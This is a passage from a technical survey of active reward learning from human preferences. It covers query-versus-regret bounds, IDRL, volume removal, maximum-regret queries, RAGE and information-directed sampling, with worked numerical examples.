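instead of Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²). For the numbers above and ε = 0.1, this lowers the count from 2.3 million to about 15,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. To keep the average loss from skipped questions below a, the agent needs ε = a/√d, which gives d³γ²/a² queries. This is close to the κd³/ε² that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove for finding a good final policy, where ε is the accuracy of that policy.

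### Rewards that are not linear

Wu and Sun's second algorithm also handles nonlinear rewards and transitions. The agent starts with prior probabilities for both and updates them as data arrive. In each round it samples one reward function and one model of the environment, computes the best policy for them, and pairs a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. It asks which trajectory is better when two reward functions drawn from the updated probabilities disagree about the pair by more than ε on average.

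The guarantee has the same form, with T^(1−β) regret and T^(2β) queries, but it is weaker in that it holds only on average over problems drawn from the prior, whereas the theorem for linear MDPs covers every problem that satisfies its assumptions. The number of queries also grows with the eluder dimension of the reward differences. The agent usually can't compute the updated probabilities exactly, so it would have to approximate them, for example by training several models on resampled data.

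When rewards have less structure, each gain in performance can take far more queries. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study rewards and transitions that are smooth functions of their inputs. Their agent must ask for one comparison in every episode. With four input dimensions and a smoothness of ν = 2, their bound on regret over K episodes is of order K^(11/12), so the bound on average regret per episode falls only as K^(−1/12). Halving that average bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons.

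### Why the power of T cannot improve

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves the lower bound for one-step problems in which the agent picks two of A actions in each round and may ask an expert which is better. Any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √A·T^(1−β) needs at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on some problem. The bound also applies to Wu and Sun's setting, because one-step problems are a special case of reinforcement learning.

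They derive it from a similar result for ordinary bandits, and two actions are enough to show the idea. Suppose action X is better than action Y by g in one world and worse by g in another. The agent can only learn which world it is in by querying rewards, and by the earlier argument about noisy labels, this takes on the order of 1/g² queries. If it makes far fewer, then in at least one of the worlds it plays the wrong action in a constant fraction of the rounds, so its regret is on the order of gT.

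Now let g be a large enough constant times T^(−β). The loss of order gT then exceeds the guaranteed regret of order T^(1−β), so the agent must ask at least on the order of 1/g² = T^(2β) questions. For T = 1,000,000 and β = 1/4, the gap g is about 0.03 and the agent needs about 1,000 questions, which agrees with the table.

This settles how the trade-off depends on T, apart from logarithmic factors, but not how it depends on d or H. Neither appears in the lower bound, and Wu and Sun acknowledge that their bounds may depend too strongly on both. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the factor d³ in the √T term of the regret to d^(3/2), for an agent that can leave planning to a standard reinforcement learning method.

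### Fewer questions when one action clearly wins

The lower bound relies on a gap that shrinks as T grows. In many real problems the best action is better than the others by a fixed amount, and Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm that takes advantage of this.

In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a patient's records. It keeps every preference function that is consistent with the expert's answers so far and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If the list has only one action, the agent plays it without asking the expert. This adds no regret, because with high probability the true function is among those it kept. If the list has several actions, the agent plays two of them and asks the expert to compare them.

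At first, the agent picks the two actions uniformly at random from the list. Once an upper estimate of its accumulated regret reaches order √T, the agent picks actions with a large estimated disadvantage less often.

If the best action beats every other by at least g in every context, the regret and the number of queries are of order

min(√T, dim/g) and min(T, dim²/g²),

where dim is the eluder dimension. The agent doesn't need to know g. For T = 1,000,000, dim = 5 and g = 0.1, these formulas give a regret of 50 and 2,500 queries, compared with 1,000 and a million in the worst case. The regret and the number of queries are both smaller because the agent needs no more questions once it has identified the best action in each context.

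These short forms omit large factors. The full query bound also contains A³ and the cube of a confidence parameter that is of order d for a linear model. With four actions, these factors raise the bound from 2,500 to 20 million, so at T = 1,000,000 the guarantee is no better than asking every time. Sekhari and colleagues suspect that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved.

Close decisions also increase the query bound. If n rounds have a gap below some level, they can add on the order of n² queries. In their earlier result for noisy labels, such rounds added only n.

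The method extends to episodes with H steps by running a separate copy for each step. At each step, the expert judges which of two actions would turn out better if the expert took over afterwards. Both bounds grow by a factor of H, and regret is measured against the expert's own policy. The agent can outperform the expert, since people may recognize a better action in a comparison even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

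### When the most informative action is a bad one

So far, more queries have always allowed lower regret. But an agent that finds the best action with as few queries as possible can have higher regret than one that uses more queries to find it. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves this for bandits in which the agent sees a noisy reward after every action, so each action is also a query.

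The example contains actions that earn little but reveal which other action is best. In a simplified version, two ordinary actions are worth 1 and 0.99, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A third action is worth 0.6 if the first ordinary action is better and 0.4 if the second is. All rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1.

To identify the best action 75% of the time, the agent needs to try the third action 46 times. With only the ordinary actions, it would need about 18,000 tries, because their average rewards differ by only 0.01. But each try of the third action loses about half a point, so the 46 tries lose between 18 and 28 points in total. An agent that picks an ordinary action at random and repeats it for 1,000 rounds loses at most 10 points, although it never finds out which action is best. Over 100,000 rounds, the wrong choice would lose 1,000 points, so testing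 first would be worthwhile.

Brukhim and colleagues prove that in a certain family of problems, finding the best action with probability 3/4 takes between d and 80d queries, where d measures difficulty, not the number of features. Any algorithm that succeeds within T queries has an expected regret of at least d/128 on some problem in the family. Another algorithm keeps its expected regret below 8√(2T log T) on all of them. Finding the best action therefore conflicts with keeping regret low if T is well below d². With the theorem's constants, this requires d to be in the tens of millions, but the simplified example shows the same conflict in 1,000 rounds.

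Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single version of their algorithm could guarantee both low regret and a good final policy. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns specially constructed bandits with numerical rewards. But it does mean that a method that needs few queries may still be unsuitable for learning on real patients or customers.

### A fixed cap on the number of labels

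A threshold limits the number of questions only indirectly. Someone with a fixed budget wants to know how much regret to expect from exactly B labels. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, answer this for one-step problems with contexts, in which the agent tries to match the best of N given policies over K actions. Each label reveals the numerical outcome of one round. Their algorithm's regret is of order

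√(KT log N) · (1 + √(T/B)),

up to further logarithms. The first factor is the usual regret when the agent sees every outcome, and the second is the price of the cap.

| Labels B | Share of rounds labelled | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 8,800 |
| 3,000 | 3% | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 23,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 69,000 |

*For T = 100,000 rounds, K = 8 actions and N = 256 policies, ignoring constants and further logarithms.*

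The first reductions in labelling raise the regret bound only modestly. Labelling only a tenth of the rounds roughly doubles it. When B is far below T, the bound is close to T√(K log N/B), so the regret is again proportional to T divided by the square root of the number of labels. Lee and Kosorok prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case, up to logarithms, even if the agent only has to stay within the cap on average.

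The agent also receives an imperfect signal after each action, without asking for it, and then decides whether to request the label. In a health app, for example, a phone can record a user's activity automatically, while the effect on the user's health is harder to measure. The agent is more likely to request a label if the policies still under consideration disagree about the action and the signal leaves the outcome uncertain.

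Requesting labels selectively could bias what the agent learns, so the agent corrects for the probability of making a request. Suppose the free signal predicts an outcome of 0.6, the true outcome is 1, and the agent requests the label with probability 0.1. If it requests the label, it records 0.6 + (1 − 0.6)/0.1 = 4.6, and otherwise it records 0.6. The average is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, which is the true outcome. A poor prediction doesn't bias this average, but it makes the recorded values noisier.

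Seeing the signal before deciding whether to request a label can matter more than the size of the budget. In one of Lee and Kosorok's examples, the outcome depends on the action in only a small fraction of rounds, and the signal identifies these rounds without revealing which action is better. An agent that sees the signal first can wait for such a round, request one useful label and keep its expected regret below ½. An agent that must decide before seeing the signal may use its whole budget on uninformative rounds. Its worst-case regret is at least T/(8B) for T rounds and a budget of B labels, which is 125 for 100,000 rounds and 100 labels.

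The benefit was smaller and less consistent on real data. Lee and Kosorok used records from a video app in which the free signal was whether a user watched for more than seven seconds and the label was the share of the video watched. They compared their full method with a version that ignored the signal when choosing which labels to request. The full method's advantage was clearest when the budget covered 4% to 8% of the 22,417 rounds. With a budget of 2%, an initial phase that labelled every round used up most of the labels. With the largest budgets, the difference shrank because both versions had enough labels.

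## Choosing queries by what they reveal about the best policy

Many of the selection rules described so far have the agent ask about the places where it knows least about the reward. Under Kong and Yang's rule, for example, the agent would ask early about a bitter food in a far corner of the grid, even if no good route went near it. Lindner and colleagues propose Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), in which the agent instead asks about whatever could change its choice of policy.

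Its premise is that the agent doesn't need an accurate model of the whole reward. The agent can ignore any reward that every good policy collects equally often. The food robot, for example, can ignore the cherry, which is on both of its routes, and a pear that neither route reaches. Learning the value of every food takes four questions, but the robot can choose between the routes after two, about the apple and the corn.

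### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about a quantity. If the quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits, and an outcome that is certain has zero.

The information gain about X from observing Y is the expected reduction in entropy:

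I(X; Y) = H(X) − (average entropy of X after observing Y).

Suppose the robot considers the apple and the corn equally likely to be the better food, and a person who is right 80% of the time names one of them as better. Whichever food the person names, the entropy of the robot's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the information gain is 0.28 bits. If the person's answer were unrelated to which food is better, the gain would be zero.

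The entropy of a normally distributed quantity with variance s² is ½ log₂(2πe·s²) bits. It depends only on the variance, so halving the standard deviation always reduces the entropy by exactly 1 bit.

### How IDRL chooses a question

IDRL requires a Bayesian model of the reward, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each answer. The updated distribution is the posterior. The agent repeats the following steps:

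1. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and computes a nearly optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies. (Drawing a possible world at random and acting optimally for it is known as Thompson sampling.)
2. It runs the candidate policies to estimate how often each one visits each state, which requires no labels. For every pair of candidates, it then calculates the entropy of the difference between their returns, and it selects the pair π₁, π₂ with the largest entropy.
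3. Among the available queries, it picks the one whose answer gives the largest information gain about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
4. It asks the question and updates the posterior.

When the label budget runs out, the agent computes a policy for the average reward function under the posterior.

The query in step 3 can compare π₁ and π₂ directly, but it can also be a rating of a single state, a score for part of a trajectory, or a comparison of two other trajectories, as long as the answer helps the robot estimate the difference between the returns of π₁ and π₂. Some answers improve the estimates of both returns without helping to estimate the difference. For example, learning the cherry's value would help the robot a lot in estimating each route's return, but not in working out which return is higher.

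For normally distributed rewards, the entropy in step 2 does not depend on how large the agent expects the difference to be. The agent could therefore pick a pair in which one policy is almost certainly better, but the candidate set makes this unlikely. If the robot expects the apple to be worth 10 more than the corn, and the difference has a variance of 5, the corn route has only about a 4 in a million chance of being better, so a random draw will hardly ever make it a candidate.

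### Why the identity of the best policy is the wrong target

Lindner and colleagues reject the more obvious rule of choosing the query that gives the most information about which policy is optimal. Under that rule, the agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is usually infeasible. It would also use queries on distinctions that hardly affect the return.

To see the second problem, suppose a robot makes two independent choices. In the first, the options differ in return by 0.01, and either is equally likely to be better. In the second, they differ by 10, and the robot is 75% sure which is better. A separate question would settle each choice. The first question gives 1 bit of information about the optimal policy and the second gives 0.81 bits, so the rule selects the first. But without an answer, the robot would lose an average return of only 0.005 on the first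 choice, compared with 2.5 on the second. IDRL selects the second question because the uncertain return differences are much larger for the second choice.

### The calculation for normally distributed rewards

IDRL is easiest to compute when the reward model is a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution. A kernel function specifies how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated, so rating one state can improve the estimates for similar ones. If the answers are weighted sums of rewards plus normal noise, the posterior is also a Gaussian process.

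Let v list how much more often π₁ visits each state than π₂ does, and let K be the covariance matrix of the rewards given the answers so far. The return difference then has variance vᵀKv. Because a larger variance means a larger entropy, the agent selects the pair of candidates with the largest variance. A query with weights c on the states and noise variance σ² reduces this variance to

vᵀKv − (vᵀKc)² / (cᵀKc + σ²).

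The best query is the one that leaves the smallest variance. As with the uncertainty width, the agent can calculate this before it asks.

For a linear reward, the standard deviation of the return difference is proportional to the uncertainty width of the difference in expected features. Step 2 of IDRL therefore searches for the pair of policies with the largest width, as REGIME does, but only among the candidate policies. Five candidates give only ten pairs to check, whereas REGIME's search over all policies is intractable.

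Suppose the food robot treats the foods as unrelated, with prior variances of 9 for the cherry, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. The cherry cancels out, so the difference between the two routes has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A noiseless answer about the cherry leaves this variance at 5, one about the corn reduces it to 4, and one about the apple reduces it to 1. IDRL therefore asks about the apple first and the corn second, after which the robot knows which route is better. A rule that queries the most uncertain reward would instead ask about the cherry first.

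The robot can also ask about whole routes. The following table adds two such questions and gives every answer a noise variance of 1.

| Question | Variance left in the return difference | Information about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 5.0 | 1.66 bits |
| Rate the apple | 1.8 | 1.16 bits |
| Rate the corn | 4.5 | 0.50 bits |
| Score the cherry-and-apple route | 3.9 | 1.90 bits |
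| Say how much better one route is than the other | 0.8 | 1.29 bits |

Scoring the whole cherry-and-apple route gives the most information about the rewards, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the routes, because the robot can't tell whether a high score is due to the cherry or the apple. In the direct comparison the cherry cancels out, so all the information is about the difference between the routes.

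In practice, people usually say only which of two options is better. Lindner and colleagues assume that, for two states with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, a person prefers the first with probability (1 + r₁ − r₂)/2. If preferring the first state is recorded as +1 and preferring the second as −1, the average answer equals r₁ − r₂. The agent can therefore treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward, although single answers are far from normally distributed.

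### Rules that learn the reward itself

Earlier methods mostly tried to narrow down the reward function. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced volume removal, in which the robot constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison will, in expectation, eliminate the largest volume of possible reward weights.

If the robot predicts that the person will choose the first trajectory with probability p, the expected volume removed is proportional to 1 − p² − (1−p)². This is largest when p = ½, regardless of why the robot is unsure. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out that two identical trajectories also give p = ½, so a question whose answer reveals nothing gets the highest possible score. They explain that volume removal worked in practice only because the optimizer tended to stop at other,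 more informative pairs. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues instead maximize the information gain about the reward weights, which they write as

H(answer) − (average entropy of the answer if the weights were known).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the robot has no idea which trajectory the person prefers but the person is sure, the gain is 1 bit. The rule therefore favours questions that are easy for the person to answer. It also suggests stopping when no remaining question would give enough information to justify asking it.

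Fifteen people tried both rules on two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) extends the information-gain rule to nonlinear rewards.

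An easy question may still be irrelevant. For example, a person can readily say whether they prefer cherries to pears, even if the answer affects no decision. When all answers are equally noisy measurements of a linear reward, the rule picks the query with the largest uncertainty width. This is the same as greedy D-optimal design, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use to choose comparisons from a batch.

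Learning the whole reward becomes more wasteful as the number of weights grows. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing queries by information gain saved queries with few dimensions, but needed more than random selection at the highest number of dimensions tested.

### Rules that consider behaviour

Before IDRL, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method in which a robot asks the question expected to change its policy most. For each possible question, the robot simulates an answer, updates the reward model and computes a new policy. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this policy and the one computed without the answer. The question's score, called expected policy divergence, is the average over the simulated answers. If no score exceeds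 a threshold, the robot doesn't ask anything.

On a simulated reaching task with a five-jointed arm, expected policy divergence performed about as well as a standard rule that looks for improvements in the reward, and it needed fewer ratings. Under the standard rule, the robot kept requesting ratings after the policy had settled. But expected policy divergence takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to update its policy for every imagined answer to every question. To save time, Daniel and colleagues suggest imagining just one optimistic answer per question, one standard deviation above the prediction.

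This shortcut can miss useful questions if policies change abruptly. Suppose the robot expects the apple to be worth 0 and the corn 3, still with variances of 4 and 1. An optimistic answer would raise the apple's value to 2 or the corn's to 4. The robot would choose the corn route in either case, so both questions score zero, although there is a 9% chance that the apple is better. The rule can also overrate a question, since an answer may change many actions without changing the return much.

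Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, ask a person to compare two paths, each of which would be a poor choice if the other were optimal. Let path P be optimal for the weights w_P and path Q for the weights w_Q. Their rule divides P's cost by Q's under w_Q, and Q's cost by P's under w_P. It adds the two ratios, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of w_P and w_Q, and shows the person the pair with the highest score. The two paths tend to differ clearly in cost, so the questions are usually easy to answer. In a simulated driving task, the simulated person chose the better path with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% when queries were chosen for information gain about the weights.

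Wilde and colleagues also give direct evidence that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for the driving task and found that the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the errors in the weights were spread evenly. With four features, their maximum regret rule and information gain led to equally good driving after ten questions, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. Maximum regret did much better for a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights. It found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the paths from information gain were still about 15% worse than the best on average after eight.

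Maximum regret works only for comparisons between two complete paths, each of which is optimal for some reward. The food robot could ask for a comparison of its two routes but couldn't ask about the apple alone. IDRL doesn't have to compare the policies directly to distinguish them, so it can use any type of query for which it can calculate the information gain.

Later research supports the focus on behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that queries that improve the reward model overall may do little to improve the policy. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer specify what the reward is for, such as ranking trajectories correctly, and ignores differences between rewards that don't affect that purpose. But sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself.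 *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with learning from demonstrations, gives the example of researchers who want to understand an animal's behaviour. In such cases, it makes sense to ask about states that a good policy would avoid.

### IDRL with neural networks

A Gaussian process needs a kernel that reflects which states are similar, and we may not know a suitable one for complex tasks. Lindner and colleagues therefore also give a version in which a neural network learns the features from comparisons of short clips under the Bradley–Terry model.

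The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. After training, the agent treats everything except the last layer as a fixed set of features, so the predicted reward is a weighted sum of them. It then uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior for the weights with a normal distribution centred on their fitted values. The covariance is H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from those values. The variance of the difference in return between two policies is now xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the difference between their expected features. The agent chooses questions as before.

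A comparison between two clips whose features differ by z adds p(1−p)·zzᵀ to H, where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome therefore get little weight. However, the calculation ignores uncertainty about the features, which may still be poor early in training.

Training new policies from scratch before every question would take too long, so the agent keeps three candidate policies alongside its main one. It periodically draws new reward weights and continues training the candidates on them. The possible questions are clips from all four policies.

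### Tests with simulated answers

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL only on simulated answers, generated from a reward function hidden from the agent. The first tests used 10 × 10 grids with randomly placed walls and 20 objects of ten types. The agent had to find the most valuable object it could reach, learning from either ratings of single cells or comparisons between pairs. With few queries, IDRL found better policies over 30 runs than random selection, information gain about the reward, and expected policy divergence. It also outperformed expected improvement, a rule for ratings that looks for states with unusually high rewards.

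Two smaller environments isolate the reasons. In one, a chain of 20 states, both actions have the same effect in the first ten states, so knowing the rewards there helps the agent little. In the other, the agent chooses between two paths and then moves back and forth at random. Every state on one path is worth 0.8, while the states on the other average 0.62 but the best is worth 0.91, so a search for the highest reward leads to the wrong path. In these small environments, IDRL usually learned a less accurate reward model across all states than the other methods, even though its policies were better.

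In the driving task, the agent controlled a car on a three-lane road with another car nearby. It could compare any two of 200 policies, each optimized for a different random reward. IDRL found a better policy with fewer queries than the alternatives, but it did only slightly better than plain information gain. The reward had only four features and a constant, so there was little irrelevant information to avoid.

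The difference was largest in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move to a goal and stop there. The agent asked for ratings of short clips, and its reward model had 39 unknown weights, three for each cell. With only 20 ratings, it couldn't learn them all.

| Method | Regret, Swimmer robot | Regret, Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
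| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidates for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

*Regret here is the final policy's shortfall in return after 20 ratings. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.*

IDRL first queried clips near the starting point, then moved on to other parts of the corridor as the robot learned to advance. The other methods queried clips from the whole corridor, including parts that didn't yet matter. Updating the candidates often was important, but it made IDRL much slower to run than the other methods.

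The neural-network version learned eight standard simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, from 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned good policies faster than choosing queries at random or by information gain about the reward. IDRL was clearly better on Hopper, about equal to the others on Walker2d, and worse than random selection on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the HalfCheetah result, because Lindner and colleagues had tuned the method's settings only on that task. They ran each task only five times, so the results for individual tasks are less certain than the average.

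These experiments support IDRL's premise most strongly when the reward has many unknown parts and few of them affect the decision. They provide weaker evidence about learning from people. In the grid, driving and corridor tasks, the agent's reward model also had the right structure from the start. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* examined this assumption in simulation and found that an overly simple reward model limited how precisely the agent could learn the reward, however well it chose its questions.

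### When IDRL can go wrong

IDRL can only distinguish between policies in its candidate set. In the example where the robot expects 0 for the apple and 3 for the corn, each random draw has a 9% chance of making the apple route a candidate. With five draws, there is a 62% chance that every candidate is the corn route. The robot is then certain that the candidates' returns don't differ, so every question scores zero, and a poorly chosen stopping rule would end the learning. Drawing new candidates before each question soon corrects this, but an agent that computes its candidates only once may never consider the better route. Lindner and colleagues don't prove a bound on how many queries IDRL needs.

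The available questions can also be inadequate. Suppose the food robot could only ask for scores of the cherry-and-apple route. Even unlimited scores would only reduce the variance of the return difference from 5 to 3.8, because the robot would know the sum of the two foods' values but not how much the apple contributes. IDRL picks the best question on the list, but it doesn't check whether the list is good enough. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between the control tasks came from the choice of possible questions. Adding clips from the candidate policies usually helped, but on the Swimmer task IDRL did better without them.

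The third problem arises when the environment changes. Once the robot knows the values of the apple and the corn, it has solved the original task without learning anything about the cherry. If someone moves a wall so that the robot must choose between the cherry and the corn, the return difference has a variance of 9, and the robot has to ask more questions. A rule for learning the whole reward would have selected the cherry first. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may be a poor choice for learning a reward that works in other environments, and suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments instead.

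How well learned behaviour transfers depends on the features. Wilde and colleagues tested learned rewards in one driving scenario, then changed the other car's starting position and tested them again. How far the chosen path fell short of the best one in the first scenario predicted the shortfall in the new scenarios well (correlation 0.92), while the error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). So a method that concentrates on behaviour can still transfer when the same features, such as speed and distance from other cars, matter everywhere. For the mobile robot, each feature described one area of the map, and neither measure predicted performance on a new route. The foods on the grid are like these areas, since knowing the value of one doesn't help with another.

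Asking questions in several environments can reduce this problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) designs environments in which a comparison reveals more about the person's preferences. In tests with ten simulated users, its learned rewards led to the right actions in separate test environments more often than the best alternative method's, by 5 percentage points on a grid and 1 point on street maps.

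## Guarantees for information-directed selection, and tests on language models

IDRL has no proven bound on the number of queries it needs, so the closest guarantees are for related rules. One of these rules comes from the transductive linear bandit problem. Lindner and colleagues compare it with IDRL in an appendix.

### Measuring some items to rank others

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that has to find the best item in one set but can only measure items in another. In one example, a bartender lets a guest taste affordable whiskies in order to recommend an expensive one. An item with features z has the value zᵀθ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. Measuring an item with features x returns xᵀθ plus noise.

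Lindner and colleagues show that reward learning has this form if the environment is finite, the list of candidate policies is fixed, and all questions are linear reward queries. The queries are the items the agent can measure, and a query's x is the sum of the features of its states. The policies are the items to rank, and a policy's z is its vector of expected features, so zᵀθ is the policy's return.

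Suppose the agent devotes a share p(x) of its queries to each x, and let A(p) be the sum of p(x)·xxᵀ. This is the design matrix per query, without the small multiple of the identity. After N queries with noise of standard deviation σ, the estimated difference in return between the best policy z\* and another policy z has a variance of σ²(z\*−z)ᵀA(p)⁻¹(z\*−z)/N. The agent can rule out z once this variance is small compared with the squared gap in return. The difficulty of the whole problem is therefore

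ψ\* = min over p of max over z ≠ z\* of (z\*−z)ᵀA(p)⁻¹(z\*−z) / ((z\*−z)ᵀθ)².

Fiez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries when the noise is normally distributed. Any algorithm that finds the best policy with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the weights are, needs at least σ²ψ\*·ln(1/(2.4δ)) queries on average.

The food robot has two routes, which differ only in the apple (0.76) and the corn (1). If each food is a separate feature and the robot spends shares p_a and p_c of its queries on these two foods, the numerator is 1/p_a + 1/p_c. Its minimum is 4, reached when both shares are one half. The squared gap is 0.24² = 0.0576, so ψ\* = 4/0.0576, or about 69.

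| Questions the robot asks | Numerator | Numerator divided by squared gap | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all four foods, equally often | 8 | 139 | 74 |
| Ratings of the apple and the corn | 4 | 69 | 37 |
| How much better one route is than the other | 1 | 17 | 9 |

*Lower bounds for δ = 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.*

The earlier estimate for this choice was 24 ratings of each food, or 48 in total, so the lower bound of 37 is realistic. Ignoring the cherry and the pear halves the number of queries, and asking about the difference directly reduces it by a further factor of four, if the person can answer that question just as precisely.

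With more than two policies, the one with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the hardest to rule out. A policy with a gap of 0.15 gives a ratio of only 44 if a single question measures that gap directly.

The best shares depend on θ, which the agent doesn't know. Fiez and colleagues therefore give an algorithm called RAGE, which works in rounds:

1. The agent calculates the shares that minimize the largest variance among the return differences of all remaining policies.
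2. It asks enough questions to estimate each of these differences to within a set tolerance.
3. It drops every policy that is clearly worse than another one, halves the tolerance and starts the next round.

For M policies, the total number of queries is ψ\*·ln(M/δ) times further logarithmic factors, which is close to the lower bound. Achieving this requires choosing later queries based on earlier answers. On some problems with d features, any plan fixed in advance, such as sending all queries in a single batch, needs about d times as many.

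For a linear reward and a very wide prior, IDRL resembles a greedy version of RAGE that handles one pair of candidates and one query at a time. RAGE optimizes over all pairs and queries together, once per round. RAGE's guarantee relies on its elimination step, which keeps the best policy with high probability. IDRL's candidates may not include the best policy, so the proof doesn't apply to IDRL.

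### What the mapping leaves out

The theory assumes that the agent knows each policy's expected features exactly. If the agent's estimates of these features are wrong, its estimates of the policies' returns are biased. Only further exploration can remove this bias, not more reward queries.

The number of policies, M, mainly makes computation harder. In the query count, M appears only inside a logarithm. For δ = 0.05, ln(M/δ) rises from 3.7 for two policies to 142 for the roughly 10⁶⁰ policies possible with 100 states and 4 actions. But RAGE would have to compare every pair of policies, which Lindner and colleagues consider infeasible.

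The goal is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the robot can choose between its two routes only when a gate is open, which happens in 1% of episodes. The gap in return falls from 0.24 to 0.0024, but the difference in expected features shrinks by the same factor, so ψ\* is still 69 and the robot needs just as many answers. An agent that only needs an ε-optimal policy could skip these questions.

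### Weighing information against regret

IDRL and RAGE are free to ask about anything because their questions don't affect the return. If an agent learns only from the rewards of its own actions, an informative action can be costly. Information-directed sampling, from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), takes this cost into account. Let Δ be the expected regret of the next action under the agent's current beliefs, and let g be the expected information gain about which action is best. The information ratio is

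Δ²/g,

the squared regret per unit of information. The agent chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the smallest ratio.

The table below applies this to the earlier bandit. Two ordinary actions are worth 1 and 0.99, in an unknown order, and a third action, worth 0.6 or 0.4, helps show which of the two is better.

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
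|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary action | 0.005 | 0.0000125 | 2 |
| The third action | 0.5 | 0.005 | 50 |
| The third action in 0.5% of rounds | 0.0075 | 0.000038 | 1.5 |

*Information in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).*

The third action gives 400 times as much information as an ordinary one, so an agent that only explores would choose it every time. An agent using information-directed sampling at first chooses it about once in 200 rounds.

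The regret bound takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the information ratio never exceeds Γ. The expected regret in round t is then at most √(Γg_t), where g_t is the information gained in that round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over T rounds is at most √(ΓT·(g₁ + … + g_T)). The agent can't learn more about the best action than there was to learn, so the total information is at most the initial entropy H₀ of the best action. The expected regret is therefore at most

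√(ΓH₀T).

For K unrelated actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling has an information ratio of at most K/2, and the ratio for information-directed sampling is never larger. The entropy of the optimal action is at most ln K. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, these bounds limit the regret of either method to about 339.

This bound holds on average over the agent's prior beliefs. The textbook *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) shows that if the smallest achievable ratio is bounded under every prior, some algorithm also has low worst-case regret, but one version of the argument doesn't identify it. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) links the ratio to lower bounds for individual problems. These lower bounds have the same kind of structure as ψ\*.

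These bounds apply to regret rather than to the number of labels, because the agent observes a reward in every round. Lindner and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm for problems with indirect feedback uses the same measure of information and weighs it against regret. IDRL leaves out regret because only the final policy counts.

### An information bonus for learning from comparisons

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, extend this approach to comparisons between trajectories. In each episode, their agent chooses the policy that maximizes

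expected return + (λ/2)·(information gain about the environment),

where the environment includes the reward function and λ sets the value of information. It runs this policy and a fixed baseline policy once each, and a person says which trajectory is better.

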